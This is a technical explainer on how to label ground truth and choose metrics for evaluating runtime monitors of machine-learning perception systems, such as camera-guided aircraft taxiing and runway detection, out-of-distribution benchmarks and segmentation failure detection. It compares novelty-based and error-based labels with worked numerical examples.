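# Defining ground truth and metrics for evaluating perception error monitors

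## What a perception monitor does and how it is scored

A perception monitor checks a learned perception model while the system is running. It gives each input or output a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers have built such monitors for cars that brake for pedestrians, drones that choose a landing site and aircraft that steer by camera. These vehicles all use neural networks to turn images into information a controller can use.

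Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a perception network learns from examples and has no written specification, so nobody can say exactly which inputs it handles well. It can also return a wrong output with high confidence. Testing before deployment will not find every such error, so a monitor is meant to catch the rest as they happen.

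To measure how well a monitor does this, an evaluator runs it on test cases and compares its alarms with labels showing which cases should have triggered one. The evaluator must choose the criteria for those labels and the metric that summarizes the comparison.

### One frame through the loop

A common test bed is an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi down a runway. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) still uses it as one of its two case studies. The most important quantity is the cross-track error, which *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) defines as the horizontal distance between the runway centreline and the long axis of the aircraft. The accident to avoid is the aircraft running off the side of the runway.

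Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, simulate a Cessna with a camera on its right wing. The camera takes an image, and a neural network turns the image into two estimates: the cross-track error p̂ and the heading error θ̂, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline. A simple controller then computes how fast to turn:

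u = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂)

Because of the minus signs, the controller steers the aircraft back toward the estimated centreline. It has no other input, so if p̂ is wrong, the turn is wrong too, and the camera takes its next image from a worse position.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, trained a network for the same task on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. They simulated 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. The network's estimates degraded immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in every run.

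Their monitor uses only the image. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, on the same clear-morning images as the position network. An autoencoder tends to rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and rebuilt images can serve as the suspicion score. This score is a heuristic that is not calculated from the aircraft's position, so how closely it tracks the real error has to be measured.

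Other monitors compute their scores from the network's inner layers, its output or a second sensor. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use the output. Their network marks known points on the runway, such as its corners, and estimates an uncertainty for each. The system finds the aircraft position that best fits those points, projects the real runway back into the image from that position, and measures the mismatch. A large mismatch means the predicted points do not fit the known shape of the runway. They do not use the network's stated uncertainty directly as the score because they expect it to be unreliable on unfamiliar images, where the network may be confident and badly wrong.

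The monitor raises an alarm when its output for a frame exceeds a threshold, and otherwise lets the frame pass. The threshold has to balance missed errors against false alarms, because a monitor that raised an alarm on every frame would never miss a bad estimate but would prevent the aircraft from making progress. A threshold, together with the rates of correct and false alarms it produces, is the monitor's operating point.

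The last step is a fallback, the action the system takes when the monitor raises an alarm. In the system of Sinha and colleagues, the aircraft brakes to a stop and does not resume. In that of Gupta and colleagues, each alarm reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second, and the normal controller takes over again at the first image that passes the monitor. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes the same slowing rule and a fallback that gets the aircraft's position from GPS. However, Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control to a human as a fallback can be hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

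### Labels turn scores into an evaluation

To judge a monitor from its scores and alarms, an evaluator also needs a label for each test case. A case is positive if the evaluator says the monitor should raise an alarm on it, and negative otherwise.

Most ways of labelling need information that the running system lacks. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) note in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* that nobody can directly check a limit on perception error that depends on the true state during operation, because the true state is unknown. An evaluator can check it in a simulator or on recorded data with a trusted reference position. These labels are therefore available only in testing, and the monitor has to work without them.

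The literature contains four main kinds of label. For a camera that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline, they work as follows.

- A novelty label marks a frame as positive if it comes from outside the training distribution (out-of-distribution, or OOD), such as a frame taken in rain when the network trained only on clear mornings.
- An error label marks a frame as positive if the estimated distance is wrong, and part of the literature calls such a frame out-of-model-scope (OMS).
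- A contract label marks a frame as positive if the estimate falls outside the set that a perception contract allows for the aircraft's true position, a perception contract being a stated limit on perception error under which a safety proof of the control loop holds.
- A closed-loop label marks a frame as positive if the aircraft, steering by its own estimates from that point on, ends up off the runway.

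Unlike a classification, which is either right or wrong, a network's distance estimate is always off by some amount, so the evaluator has to choose how large an error to label as wrong.

The same frame can be positive under one label and negative under another. In a made-up example, it is raining, the network has never trained on rain, and the aircraft is close to the centreline. The network's estimate is off by 0.9 metres. The evaluator counts anything beyond 0.5 metres as wrong, the contract allows 1.3 metres, and the aircraft would have stayed on the runway. The frame is positive under the novelty and error labels and negative under the other two, so the same alarm is correct or false depending on the label. Ferreira and colleagues observe that moving between the novelty and error labels only requires changing the binary labels on the test cases.

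The evaluator also has to decide whether a single case is one frame or a whole run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses whole runs. A positive is a run in which the robot fails, and one warning at any moment of that run counts as a detection. When cases are runs, the evaluator needs a separate measure of how early the warning came. Counts per frame and per run are not comparable, even for the same monitor on the same recordings.

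### Counting hits and misses

Once every case has a label and the score has a threshold, each case falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. A true positive is a positive case that raised an alarm, and a false negative is a positive case that did not. A false positive is a negative case that raised an alarm, and a true negative is a negative case that did not.

The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 frames from the taxiing camera. The contract label has a fixed limit, so a frame is positive when the estimate is off by more than 1.3 metres.

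| | Positive: off by more than 1.3 m | Negative: within 1.3 m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 true positives | 45 false positives | 125 |
| No alarm | 20 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of positives that raise an alarm, which in the table is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Papers also call it the true-positive rate (TPR) or recall. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of negatives that raise an alarm, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that fall on positives, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Unlike the other two rates, it measures how often an alarm is correct.

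Precision depends on how common positives are. The base rate is the share of positives among all the cases met in operation. It need not match the share in a test set, since an evaluator can fill a test set with as many rainy frames as they like. If π is the base rate, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

With π at 10%, as in the table, this again gives a precision of 64%. If only 1% of frames in operation were positive, and the monitor kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would drop to about 14%.

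These figures are all computed at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. AUROC, the area under that curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every positive scores above every negative, and random scores would give 0.5.

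To illustrate the equivalence, suppose three positive frames score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four negative frames score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in eleven of the twelve positive-negative pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. The area under the curve is the same. A threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three positives with no false alarms, and lowering it to 0.35 catches the third but also raises one false alarm among the four negatives.

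According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, evaluators typically treat failures as positives, report the rates at a fixed threshold, and often add AUROC, which measures ranking independently of the threshold. AUROC has weaknesses, especially where false alarms must be rare. Some papers instead report the detection rate at the threshold where 95% of negatives pass. Exactly 95% of negatives pass in the table, so this figure would be 80%.

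### Shares of all cases

A different way of counting comes from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. They ask how much hazard a monitor removes (its safety gain), how much it leaves (the residual hazard), and how much useful operation it gives up (the availability cost). Their general definitions compare what the whole system can expect to happen with and without the monitor. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use a simpler version that needs only the confusion matrix. With n test cases in total:

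- safety gain = true positives / n, the share of all cases that are bad outputs and that the monitor rejects
- residual hazard = false negatives / n, the share that are bad outputs and that the monitor accepts
- availability cost = false positives / n, the share that are good outputs and that the monitor rejects

For the invented table, these are 0.080, 0.020 and 0.045. The first two always add up to the share of the perception model's outputs that are bad without any monitor, here 0.100. The counting form assumes that every bad output is equally hazardous and that rejecting one removes its hazard completely.

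Dario and colleagues applied it to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used an error label, which marked an image as bad if the network missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely enough. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images. One of their monitors compares the network's internal values with those the network produced for correct detections in training. For every 1,000 images, this monitor rejected about 40 bad outputs (a safety gain of 0.040), let about 162 bad outputs through (a residual hazard of 0.162) and rejected about 66 good ones (an availability cost of 0.066).

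They also put two more monitors in front of it. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is specified to work. The second compares brightness and three other image properties with the training images. Together, the three monitors raised the safety gain to 0.097 and the availability cost to 0.311.

The detection rate is the safety gain divided by the share of bad outputs, and the false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of good outputs. For the single monitor, the detection rate is 0.040 / 0.202, or about 20%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.066 / 0.798, or about 8%.

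A monitor's safety gain and detection rate can move in opposite directions when the test set changes. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the same images, the network was wrong on 81.6% of them. The single monitor's detection rate fell from about 20% to about 6%, but its safety gain rose slightly, from 0.040 to 0.047, because there were many more bad outputs to reject.

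## The view that positives are novel inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the novelty label through the monitor that would reproduce it perfectly. Let D be the set of all inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The perfect novelty monitor m* gives each input x one of two values:

m*(x) = 0 if x is in D, and 1 if it is not

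A value of 1 is an alarm. This definition does not depend on the perception model, so two networks trained on the same images share the same labels, even if one makes twice as many mistakes.

Nobody can check directly whether an image is in D, because a training set is a finite sample and does not specify what else its source could have produced. By convention, evaluators instead hold out some images from the same source before training, treat them as negatives, and take positives from elsewhere.

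Some evaluators use unseen classes as positives, that is, images whose true class is not among the answers the network can give. They take these images from another dataset, or leave a few classes out of training and test on those. Others alter the conditions, for example by adding noise or simulated rain, or by training on sunny images and testing on snowy ones. This is called covariate shift, where the input looks different but still has a valid answer. A third group uses adversarial attacks, which are tiny, deliberate changes to the input that make a network fail with high confidence.

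Guérin and colleagues used all of these in their experiments. One base dataset was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Its held-out images were the negatives. The positives came from three other datasets, from brightened, blurred and pixelated copies of the held-out images, and from three attack algorithms. With two more base datasets, this gave 27 test sets.

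Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use a narrower definition, under which an input is novel only if its true class was absent from training. They also explain that the usual practice of taking positives from a separate dataset can make detection too easy, because those images may differ from the negatives in many ways unrelated to class, and a monitor can succeed by detecting those differences. They instead split the classes of a single dataset at random into trained and unseen ones, so that both groups look alike. Methods that learn without class labels do well on common benchmarks but failed this test. In one case, the features of a network trained on faces without expression labels barely responded to eyebrows or mouths, so a monitor built on them could not detect an unseen expression.

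### The case for labelling novelty

Novelty labels are easier to produce than error labels. Labelling errors for the taxiing camera requires the aircraft's true distance from the centreline in every frame, whereas an evaluator can label a whole recording as novel just by knowing that it was raining. Novelty labels also stay the same when engineers retrain or replace the network, so one test set can be used throughout a project.

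The argument is strongest for unseen classes. A classifier that can only output "cat" or "dog" will always misclassify a frog, so an alarm on the frog never rejects a correct output. Guérin and colleagues accept this point, although they reject novelty labels as a general way to evaluate monitors.

The taxiing camera is a harder case because its output has no classes. An aircraft in the rain still has a true distance from the centreline, and the network may estimate it well. The case for an alarm on such a frame has to rest on the evidence behind the system's approval. A regulator approved the network based on engineers' tests in certain conditions, and those tests gave no reason to expect it to be right in others. Dario and colleagues reason similarly. They accept that a network may work outside its ODD, but they leave such cases out of their framework because the system should not have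 given the network those inputs.

Aviation guidance supports part of this argument. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to design a system that can monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD boundaries where "performance is guaranteed", in both the range and the distribution of each input parameter. EASA also expects the written requirements for the machine-learning component to cover detection of out-of-distribution inputs.

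In the same document, EASA also asks for monitoring to check whether outputs stay within specified performance limits and whether the system's confidence in them stays at a specified level, so it does not treat novelty as the only reason for an alarm.

EASA's vocabulary also differs from that of the machine-learning literature. EASA calls an input an outlier if at least one ODD parameter is out of range. It calls an input a novelty if it is inside the ODD as written but would have been outside had the engineers described the ODD correctly with at least one more parameter. Suppose the ODD for a taxiing camera limits rain and fog but does not mention low sun, and glare hides the centreline. A frame with this glare is a novelty in EASA's sense, and it shows that the specification is incomplete.

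EASA presented Issue 02 as a first set of objectives, not as definitive guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. EASA (2026) later released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. EASA still links approval to tested conditions. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

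### What common suspicion scores measure

Even if novelty is the right label, monitors still have to detect it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most popular kinds of monitor cannot do so reliably, because they take their scores from a classifier that has only learned to tell its training classes apart.

Feature-based scores measure how far an input's internal representation is from those of the training images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely the training features spread in each direction. These scores can fail because nothing in training makes a network learn features that its task does not require. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures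 of dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Confidence-based scores measure a network's uncertainty about which training class to choose. But a familiar image can be ambiguous, and a novel one can look clearly like one of the training classes. Li and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its images show objects from several classes, so the network's uncertainty is high even though the images are familiar. When the researchers used only these images as negatives, AUROC against novel images was around 0.6. They also ran 14 networks with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the thresholds accepted more than 60% of novel images as well.

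To see how much a better score could help, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and novel images. This gives it information that an ordinary monitor lacks. They call the gap between its AUROC and 1 the irreducible error. They reason that if the oracle cannot separate the two groups with examples of both, no score computed from the same features will.

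The novel images in the hardest test came from ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked set of classes that are not in ImageNet-1k. The oracle's error in separating them from familiar images fell only slowly as networks got larger, and it stayed above 5% even with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. This error may not be irreducible, since the oracle is a linear classifier and a more flexible one might separate the same features better. But the best of six ordinary scores consistently did worse than the oracle, so the monitors people actually use make more errors than the 5% suggests.

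Much of the remaining gap came from features that did not help recognise the novel images. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but they needed examples of the novel images to find those directions. For one network, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on two other sets.

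An alternative is to ignore the classifier and model the distribution of the training inputs directly. Li and colleagues show why this can also fail, with an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs is centred at 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar. If low likelihood counts as suspicious, AUROC is about 0.86. A model centred far below 0 describes the familiar inputs badly, but larger inputs then count as more suspicious, and AUROC rises to about 0.92. The best score depends on the ratio of an input's likelihood under the novel distribution to its likelihood under the familiar one, and a model of the familiar inputs estimates only the second.

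Li and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between detecting a shift and generalising across it. For example, engineers design networks to give the same answer when an object moves within the image, so the answers are a poor signal that something has changed. In one experiment, they made a network more sensitive with outlier exposure, which trains it to make low-confidence predictions on a set of example outliers. This improved detection on most unseen-class test sets but reduced accuracy on altered images by more than 10%. They suggest that for noisy images or scans from a new hospital, users may prefer a model that stays accurate despite the change to one that only flags it.

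This matters most for labels based on altered conditions. If engineers train the taxiing network to handle rain but don't add rain to the conditions the evaluator counts as familiar, every rainy frame is still labeled positive, and the evaluation penalizes a monitor for correctly accepting the network's output. EASA's definition of robustness includes maintaining performance on out-of-distribution cases, which EASA also wants systems to detect.

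Dario and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the mismatch between scores and labels. An alarm based on a network's features or outputs could mean that the input is unusual or that the network has misread an ordinary one, so they would judge any monitor that uses those signals by whether the network was right. They would reserve novelty detection for monitors that examine only the inputs and related sensor data.

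### Where novelty begins

For altered conditions, the evaluator also has to decide how much change makes an input novel. Guérin and colleagues illustrated the difficulty by brightening the CIFAR-10 test images in steps. The accuracy of a ResNet-34 network fell from 0.937 on the original images (a brightness factor of 1) to 0.804 at a factor of 2, 0.552 at 3 and 0.379 at 4. There is no obvious point in this decline at which the images stop belonging to the training distribution.

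Suppose an evaluator builds a test set with equal numbers of images at all four levels. The table shows the effect of each possible boundary, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Images labelled novel | Positives the network gets right | Negatives the network gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 2 and above | 58% | 6% |
| Factor 3 and above | 47% | 13% |
| Factor 4 only | 38% | 24% |

Every row uses the same images and network. A monitor scores higher for rejecting many correct outputs when the boundary is early, and for accepting many wrong ones when it is late. Guérin and colleagues used a factor of 3 in their own test sets.

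Unseen classes have a clearer boundary. A picture of a dinosaur is plainly novel for a network trained on CIFAR-10. But it is still hard to say whether a photograph of a dog belongs to the dog class once brightness has washed out most of the animal.

Guérin and colleagues also question the negatives. They cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new samples almost never lie between the training samples in data with as many dimensions as images have, and they infer that only the training images are unambiguously familiar. This seems too strict, because a new sample from the training distribution is in D by definition, wherever it lies. But the result does show that an evaluator cannot find the boundary just by checking whether an image lies between known ones.

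They also consider defining a set of images as novel if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. This definition is unambiguous once the limit is chosen, but it makes the label depend on the network, and it applies to a whole set of images. An operator could use it to notice that performance has declined over a month, but an evaluator cannot use it to decide whether a particular frame should have raised an alarm.

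### Checking the images by hand

Human annotators can also decide which inputs count as novel. Guérin and colleagues describe a 2022 test set for ImageNet that kept only images that two annotators had independently judged to be novel. They object that images people find difficult are not necessarily difficult for a network. Requiring both annotators to agree also removes the less obvious cases, which a monitor will still encounter in operation.

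Hand-checking has been more useful for finding plain mistakes. Many test sets contain supposedly novel images of familiar things. *ICONIC-444* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In categorical contamination, the classes overlap, as when "hayfield" is a novel class and "hay" a familiar one. In incidental contamination, a familiar object happens to be in the picture, such as an airplane in an image of the sky. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) notes that in some widely used test sets, more than half the images contain objects from familiar classes.

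When an image labelled "novel" shows only familiar objects, a monitor that correctly raises no alarm is scored as having missed a positive. If 200 of the 1,000 "novel" images in a test set were like this, a monitor that made no mistakes would have a detection rate of only 80%.

Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, built a clean test set called NINCO to fix this. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes and that its creators inspected every image by hand. With the familiar objects removed, many monitors worked better than earlier results had suggested. Many combinations of monitor and network still failed even very simple tests, so contamination explained only some of the poor scores.

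More recent results suggest clean test sets can still differ greatly in difficulty. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports the best of 21 monitors on each test set, all applied to the same strong classifier, with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass. The best monitor missed 12.2% of the novel images in a cleaned collection of older test sets, 16.9% in NINCO and 18.8% in ImageNet-OOD. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best monitor was chosen separately for each set. On the new benchmark, the share missed was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, or roughly 64%. Its novel images come from ImageNet-1k's own validation set, which evaluators normally treat as a source of negatives, so the usual convention can mislabel novel images as negatives as well as familiar images as positives.

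Mistakes can also come from the data used to build the monitor. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a benchmark that labelled a class as novel but left its images in the data used to teach the monitor what was normal. This can make the supposedly novel images score as more familiar than the negatives. Pretraining causes a related problem, because a network may have been trained on images similar to those in the test set. *ICONIC-444* warns that this can inflate results, and offers 3.1 million images from a specialised industrial setting as an alternative.

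Object detectors have had similar trouble. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found familiar classes among the novel images in the standard benchmark for these networks, which casts doubt on earlier results. The benchmark also scores only the boxes that a detector draws, so it misses the failure when a detector ignores an unknown object completely.

### A boundary set by the operational design domain

When a system has a written ODD, evaluators can label inputs outside it as positive. For example, if a specification allowed brightness factors up to 2.5, images at a factor of 2 would be negative and images at 3 would be positive. Anyone with the specification and the brightness measurements would assign the same labels.

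These labels can disagree with ones based on the training distribution. For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues set limits on the aircraft's distance, approach angles and attitude, and found that only 64% of the dataset's 12,212 training images met them. The other images would count as familiar because they came from the same dataset, but they were outside the ODD, and the researchers removed them before training. The ODD also required clear daylight and good weather, but the dataset had no weather records, so the researchers could check only position and attitude.

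Someone still has to choose the limits of an ODD. EASA describes this as an iterative process in which engineers may restrict the ODD to conditions where the network performs well enough. It also suggests that the network's performance could determine when they stop adjusting the limits. Labels based on such limits depend on the network and may have to change when engineers replace the network. This dependence removes one of the main advantages of labeling by novelty.

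The ODD can also include conditions that the training images barely cover. Dario and colleagues count such inputs as a separate threat and assign them to a different monitor from the one that checks the ODD. The network can still be badly wrong on a frame from a clear morning that is well within the ODD and much like the training images. Whether positives are defined as inputs outside the ODD or as inputs unlike the training images, the evaluator labels that frame negative and counts an alert on it as a false alarm.

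## The view that positives are wrong outputs

Under an error label, a clear-morning frame with a bad estimate is positive, because all that matters is whether the network's output is right. Guérin and colleagues define this label, like the novelty label, through the monitor that would reproduce it perfectly. Let f be the perception model and Ω(x) the true answer for input x. The model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

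D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

The ideal monitor for f is then

m_f*(x) = 0 if x is in D_f, and 1 if it is not

Two networks trained on the same images usually make different mistakes, so each has its own scope and its own ideal monitor. To assign the labels, an evaluator needs the true answer and the network's output for every test case.

### Novelty as a proxy for error

Guérin and colleagues argue that novelty detection began as a proxy, an easier substitute for the task researchers care about. Researchers assumed that a network would do well on inputs similar to its training data and badly on others. Guérin and colleagues see no need for a proxy in evaluation, because an evaluator with labelled images can run the network on them and count its mistakes directly.

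Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make a similar case in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They point out that in most papers on novelty detection, researchers promise to catch a classifier's failures but test whether the monitor can pick out shifted data. In their example, a classifier that tells apes from bears sees a kind of ape that was not in its training images. People can disagree about whether that picture is an outlier, but "ape" is still the right answer.

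Novelty and error labels differ when a network handles a novel input correctly. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) notes that every scan from a new hospital is technically out of distribution, but a network may fail on only some of them. Rejecting the scans that the network handles correctly makes the system less available without making it safer.

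Dario and colleagues saw this with their runway detector. When they added medium fog to the test images, the network's error rate rose from 20% to 26%. Their novelty monitor, which checks brightness and three other image properties, raised an alarm on 76% of the wrong outputs and 79% of the right ones. It was detecting the fog, and its alarms didn't help identify which foggy images the network had misread.

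The labels also differ when a network gets a familiar input wrong. This is the more dangerous mismatch, because a monitor that accepts every familiar input passes the error to the rest of the system.

### The perfect novelty detector experiment

In 2022, Guérin and colleagues measured the effect of both mismatches by simulating a perfect novelty detector. They knew which test images were novel, so they counted an alarm on each of those and none on the others. They did this for 27 test sets and two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, and scored the alarms against error labels. Recall below 1 meant the network had made errors on familiar images, which the detector accepted. Precision below 1 meant the network had been right on some novel images, which the detector rejected.

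On unseen classes, a flawless novelty detector always had a precision of 1, because the network's answers there are all wrong. But its median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these tests it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. Its recall was even lower for altered conditions and adversarial attacks, where its precision also fell substantially.

The networks' ordinary error rates explain much of the loss on unseen classes. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) used the same pretrained networks and reports that the DenseNet classified 93% of familiar images correctly for CIFAR-10 and 73% for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Suppose a test set has 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from unseen classes. With CIFAR-10, the network makes 70 errors on the familiar images and 1,000 on the others, so the perfect detector catches 1,000 of the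 1,070 errors, or 93%. With CIFAR-100, it catches 1,000 of 1,270, or 79%.

These figures depend heavily on how many novel images the evaluator includes. If only 1% of inputs in operation came from unseen classes, then out of 10,000 inputs the CIFAR-10 network would misclassify all 100 novel ones and about 693 of the 9,900 familiar ones. The perfect novelty detector would catch only about 13% of these errors.

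The ResNet-34 was right on 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 images and 55.2% of those brightened by a factor of 3. With 1,000 of each, a detector that flagged every brightened image and no originals would catch 448 of the 511 errors, or 88%, but 552 of its 1,000 alarms would be for correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues also found that comparing six real monitors gave different results under the two labels. The error label changed their view of how to build a monitor. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images as examples of normal input, but the ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving out misclassified images when fitting one type of monitor raised its average recall on errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while average precision stayed at about 0.68.

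### When a detection counts as wrong

The boxes an object detector draws around objects almost never match the true boxes exactly. Evaluators usually measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They count a box as correct if its IoU with a true box is above a threshold.

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and the detector draws one of the same size, 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but wrong at 0.7. Dario and colleagues chose 0.7, rather than the 0.5 they say most applications use, because a landing system has to locate the runway accurately.

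The evaluator then has to turn judgements about boxes into one label for the whole image. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, monitor detectors that find vehicles and people in driving images. They explain that earlier studies based the label on mean average precision, a summary of detection quality averaged over object classes, which can hide a single missed object. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitor a detector that uses lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and they consider only road users in the area ahead of the car. Their rules differ from those of Dario and colleagues in several ways:

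| Study | A detection matches an object if | The image or frame is wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Dario and colleagues | IoU reaches 0.7 | the detector misses a runway or draws a false box |
| Keser and Knoll | the class is right and IoU reaches 0.5 | the detector misses any object |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | the class is right and the centres are within 3 metres | the detector misses any road user up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side |

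If a single miss makes the whole frame wrong, a monitor could score well just by recognising busy streets, because frames with more objects have more chances of a miss. For example, if a detector missed each object independently with a probability of 2%, a frame with one object would be wrong 2% of the time, and a frame with 20 objects about 33% of the time.

The results of Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that crowding does affect the scores. One of their baseline monitors treated a frame as suspicious when the detector's highest confidence was low. Its AUROC was 0.436, worse than chance. They think this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so the detector is more likely to be very confident about at least one of them.

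They also varied the matching distance from 1 to 4 metres. AUROC rose as the distance got shorter, while the false-alarm rate at 95% detection stayed roughly the same. Two papers can thus report different AUROCs partly because they use different matching distances.

### Errors that come in degrees

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, for example to outline a tumour, so its output can be wrong by any amount. Medical studies often measure how well the predicted region matches the labelled one with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Dice and IoU both run from 0 to 1, but the same threshold is stricter for IoU, because an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.67.

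Researchers have not settled on a threshold for failure. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) counts a Dice score below 0.5 as a failure. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), which covers structures throughout the body, uses 0.7 and repeats the analysis with 0.5. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) sets the threshold relative to each task's scores, for example by counting the lowest third as failures. With a relative threshold, the share of outputs counted as failures stays about the same no matter how good the networks are.

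Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, show how much the threshold can matter. Their network outlines surgical instruments in video. Of the 825 frames they tested it on, 14 were failures at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and 57 were failures at 0.75. They used the network's entropy, a measure of how undecided it is about each pixel, as a suspicion score. Its AUROC was 0.764 at the 0.5 threshold and 0.483 at 0.75. Many of the additional failures were masks that looked plausible but left out part of an instrument or extended past its edge, and the network's entropy could be low on these. The frames came from only three operations, so the exact AUROC values are very uncertain.

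Zenk and colleagues argue that no single definition of a faulty segmentation suits every use. They accept a threshold when the application provides a natural one, but otherwise prefer to keep the error continuous, for example as 1 minus the Dice score. *Better than Average* (2026) does the same. An evaluator can then measure how much error remains in the outputs the monitor accepts, without calling each output right or wrong. This avoids treating a score of 0.49 as a failure and 0.51 as a success.

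Even with continuous errors, some suspicion scores cannot be computed when a network misses a structure completely, because there is no outlined region to compute them from. *IMPACT-Seg* leaves these cases out of its detection metrics and reports them separately as undetectable failures. Readers need both figures, since the metrics alone omit some of the worst errors.

With video, the evaluator also has to decide how long an error must last. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026) counts a frame as a failure if the IoU is below 0.5, or if the network outlines an object that is not there. It focuses on failures that last at least a second, because shorter ones often resolve by themselves.

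The same choice arises when a network estimates a number, such as a steering angle or a distance. Ferreira and colleagues suggest either setting an error threshold or comparing the average error on accepted and rejected images. A threshold of 0.5 metres for the taxiing camera would also be a matter of choice, unless the evaluator derived it from the error the controller can tolerate, as in a perception contract.

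### Two error labels for one monitor

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested the same kinds of monitor with a broad error label and a narrow one. They monitored a camera-based object detector on a public set of driving images. Their monitor uses the weather, road type, time of day and measurements such as brightness and contrast, rather than the detector's internal workings, and learns fuzzy rules that link these conditions to errors. A fuzzy rule can partly apply to a situation, depending on how closely the situation resembles a typical example. The monitor learned ten groups of conditions and classified the detector as unreliable in two, including a dark city street on a clear night.

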